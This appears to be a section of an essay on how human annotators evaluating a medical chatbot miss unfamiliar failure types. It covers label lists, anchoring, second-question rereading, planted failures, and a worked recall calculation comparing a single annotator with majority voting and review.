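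Of the 44 doctors who got the television line, 33 mentioned it (75 per cent), compared with 10 of the 46 who got the sentence about pupils (22 per cent). A chatbot's unfamiliar failure is often more like the sentence about pupils, because it has the right tone and vocabulary but doesn't belong. The 22 per cent may understate how many doctors noticed that sentence. They had to report abnormalities, so some may have noticed it but seen no reason to mention normal pupils. In a pilot of the study, people asked to look for inserted text found it readily. This suggests that what readers notice depends heavily on what they are asked to look for, although the pilot was not a controlled comparison.

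*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) reports that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. Robson and Tangen see this as a sign of expertise, since the analysts had learned to filter out whatever didn't help them match prints. Such filtering is efficient when the task stays the same, but it may cause experienced annotators to miss a new failure type.

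### When the list has no place for it

An annotator who does notice the allergy failure still has to label it. If the form offers only "wrong dose", "missed emergency", "invented reference", "manipulation" and "no fault", the annotator must choose a label that doesn't fit. Choosing "no fault" leaves the failure unrecorded, while choosing "wrong dose" counts it as another dosing error, and the developer may respond by correcting the dosing information.

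Agreement between annotators won't reveal the problem, because three people who all choose "wrong dose" from the same list agree perfectly. Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions also raise agreement. Berzak and colleagues cite an example from 1993, in which annotators agreed on 92.8 per cent of labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5 per cent when they corrected a program's output.

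An "other" option, like the extra category for red-teamers' finds, keeps an unfamiliar failure separate from the listed types, and a required description lets the developer see what it was. Annotators might avoid the option because it takes more typing, especially if they earn a fixed amount per reply. Requiring a short reason for every failure label would make "other" no more work than "wrong dose". This remedy is inferred from how a closed list works, and there is no direct test of whether it leads annotators to report more new types.

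### An unaided judgement and a different question

Another remedy is to hide the model's suggestion until the annotator has made a judgement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts for what they revealed about the speaker, and saw a language model's labels only afterwards. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. The model caught several cases that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which belonged under "vegetarian".

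The annotators could therefore benefit from the model without starting from its answer. But *WhoSaidIt* had no comparison group that saw the suggestions first, so it shows that the procedure is workable but doesn't measure how much anchoring it prevents. The two experiments on suggested labels give a better reason to use the procedure. The software should also save the first judgement separately, since annotators may move towards the model's answer when they revise.

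Berzak and colleagues propose a less laborious method, in which people correct the labels that several programs agree on and label the rest from scratch. They didn't test the full procedure, but they found that wrongly approved labels caused most of their harm where the two programs disagreed. Judges preferred the key based on a person's labels 74 to 85 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 52 to 58 per cent where the programs agreed. Using this method for unfamiliar failures would be risky, because two language models with similar training might both miss the same failure.

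Having annotators read a second time with a different question has more experimental support, though only from visual search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that replaced the question "Is there a target?" with "Which item looks most like the target?" With the new question, people no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. The extra misses came back when other researchers followed it by asking whether the chosen item really was a target.

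For the medical chatbot, the second question could be "Which sentence would worry you most if a patient acted on it?" Annotators would have to pick a sentence even when the reply is harmless, so someone would have to check many false leads. A different person could do the checking, since the experiment suggests that the first reader may talk themselves out of a correct choice. However, people in the visual experiments knew what the target looked like, so it is an inference that the second question would help annotators find unfamiliar failures.

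Anything found in the first reading could also be hidden during the second. Adamo and colleagues report that people were better at finding a second target if the first one disappeared after they found it, or if the same display came back later without it. For example, a marked dosing error could be greyed out so that the annotator looks only at the rest of the reply. Adding a second reader is less certain to help, because studies have reached different conclusions about whether double reading reduces the effect of rarity.

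### Planting failures

An organiser can also mix planted failures into the real material. Airport security does this by projecting images of guns and explosives into scans of travellers' bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their work.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of the real trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback increased the share of real Ts that students found, with hardly any false alarms. The improvement was about the same whether the extra trials came in one block, where half had a T, or were spread through the session, where all had a T.

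In a later experiment, people searched for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes resembling the frequently planted letter but did not inspect more items overall. If this carries over to text, planting wrong doses would make annotators better at finding wrong doses but would barely help them find other errors.

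Other results are also modest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that a 2007 study tested seven remedies and only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection. It also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Planted failures may be more useful for measuring what annotators miss than for improving their detection.

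To test whether annotators notice unfamiliar types of failure, someone outside the annotation team has to write failed replies to plant among the chatbot's real ones, perhaps based on user complaints that the annotators haven't seen. The organiser should keep the types secret until the test is over and then replace them, because annotators will know them once they have been explained. The organiser also has to remove the planted replies from the data before anyone counts the chatbot's real failures. The test still covers only failures that its writer could imagine.

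### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose the medical chatbot has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 100 contain known failures and 20 contain unfamiliar ones. If the annotators catch 90 per cent of the known failures and 30 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, they find 90 + 6 = 96 of the 120. Their overall recall, the share of real failures they catch, is 80 per cent, even though they have missed 14 of the 20 unfamiliar failures.

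Unfamiliar failures make up 17 per cent of all failures but only 6 per cent of those found. If the form has no "other" option, the annotators may file even the ones they find under known types, and the developer will see no sign of anything new.

Planting 50 known failures would not show how well the annotators catch unfamiliar ones. They would catch about 45 of the 50, or 90 per cent, even if they caught no unfamiliar failures at all. The organiser might then divide the 96 real failures they found by 0.9, estimate that the outputs contain about 107, and conclude that the annotators missed 11, when they actually missed 24.

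Planting 50 failures of unfamiliar types would reveal the problem, because the annotators would catch only about 15. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their recall would then run from about 18 to 45 per cent, which is imprecise but far below 90. The 50 failures should cover many types, since 50 versions of the allergy failure would measure only whether annotators notice forgotten allergies.

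Rereading outputs that the annotators passed would be a more direct check but would take much more work. If they raised no false alarms, they passed 9,904 outputs, 14 of which contain unfamiliar failures. A random sample of 500 would include 0.7 of those 14 on average, so even a perfect reader would often find none.

A team might instead have three annotators read everything and accept a failure only if at least two of them mark it. The table compares this rule with sending every reply that anyone marked to a reviewer who always judges correctly. The comparison assumes that each annotator has the same chances as before and that their misses are independent.

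| Method | Known failures found, of 100 | Unfamiliar failures found, of 20 | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 90 | 6 | 80% |
| At least two of three | 97 | 4 | 85% |
| Any of three, then review | 100 | 13 | 94% |

The majority vote raises overall recall but finds fewer unfamiliar failures than a single annotator does. Each person has only a 30 per cent chance of noticing one, so two people will seldom notice the same one. When only one person does, the vote discards the failure as that person's mistake. Reviewing disagreements keeps these cases but requires checking every false alarm. *WhoSaidIt* used a similar review but compared people's labels with a model's, and did not measure whether the review found new categories.

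The real gain would probably be smaller, because three annotators with the same training tend to miss the same things, and a reviewer can also fail to recognise an unfamiliar failure. Even under the generous assumptions, all three annotators would pass about 7 of the 20 replies. Those 7 would produce no disagreement to review, so the team should also give some unanimously passed replies to a reader who has a different background and is asked a different question.
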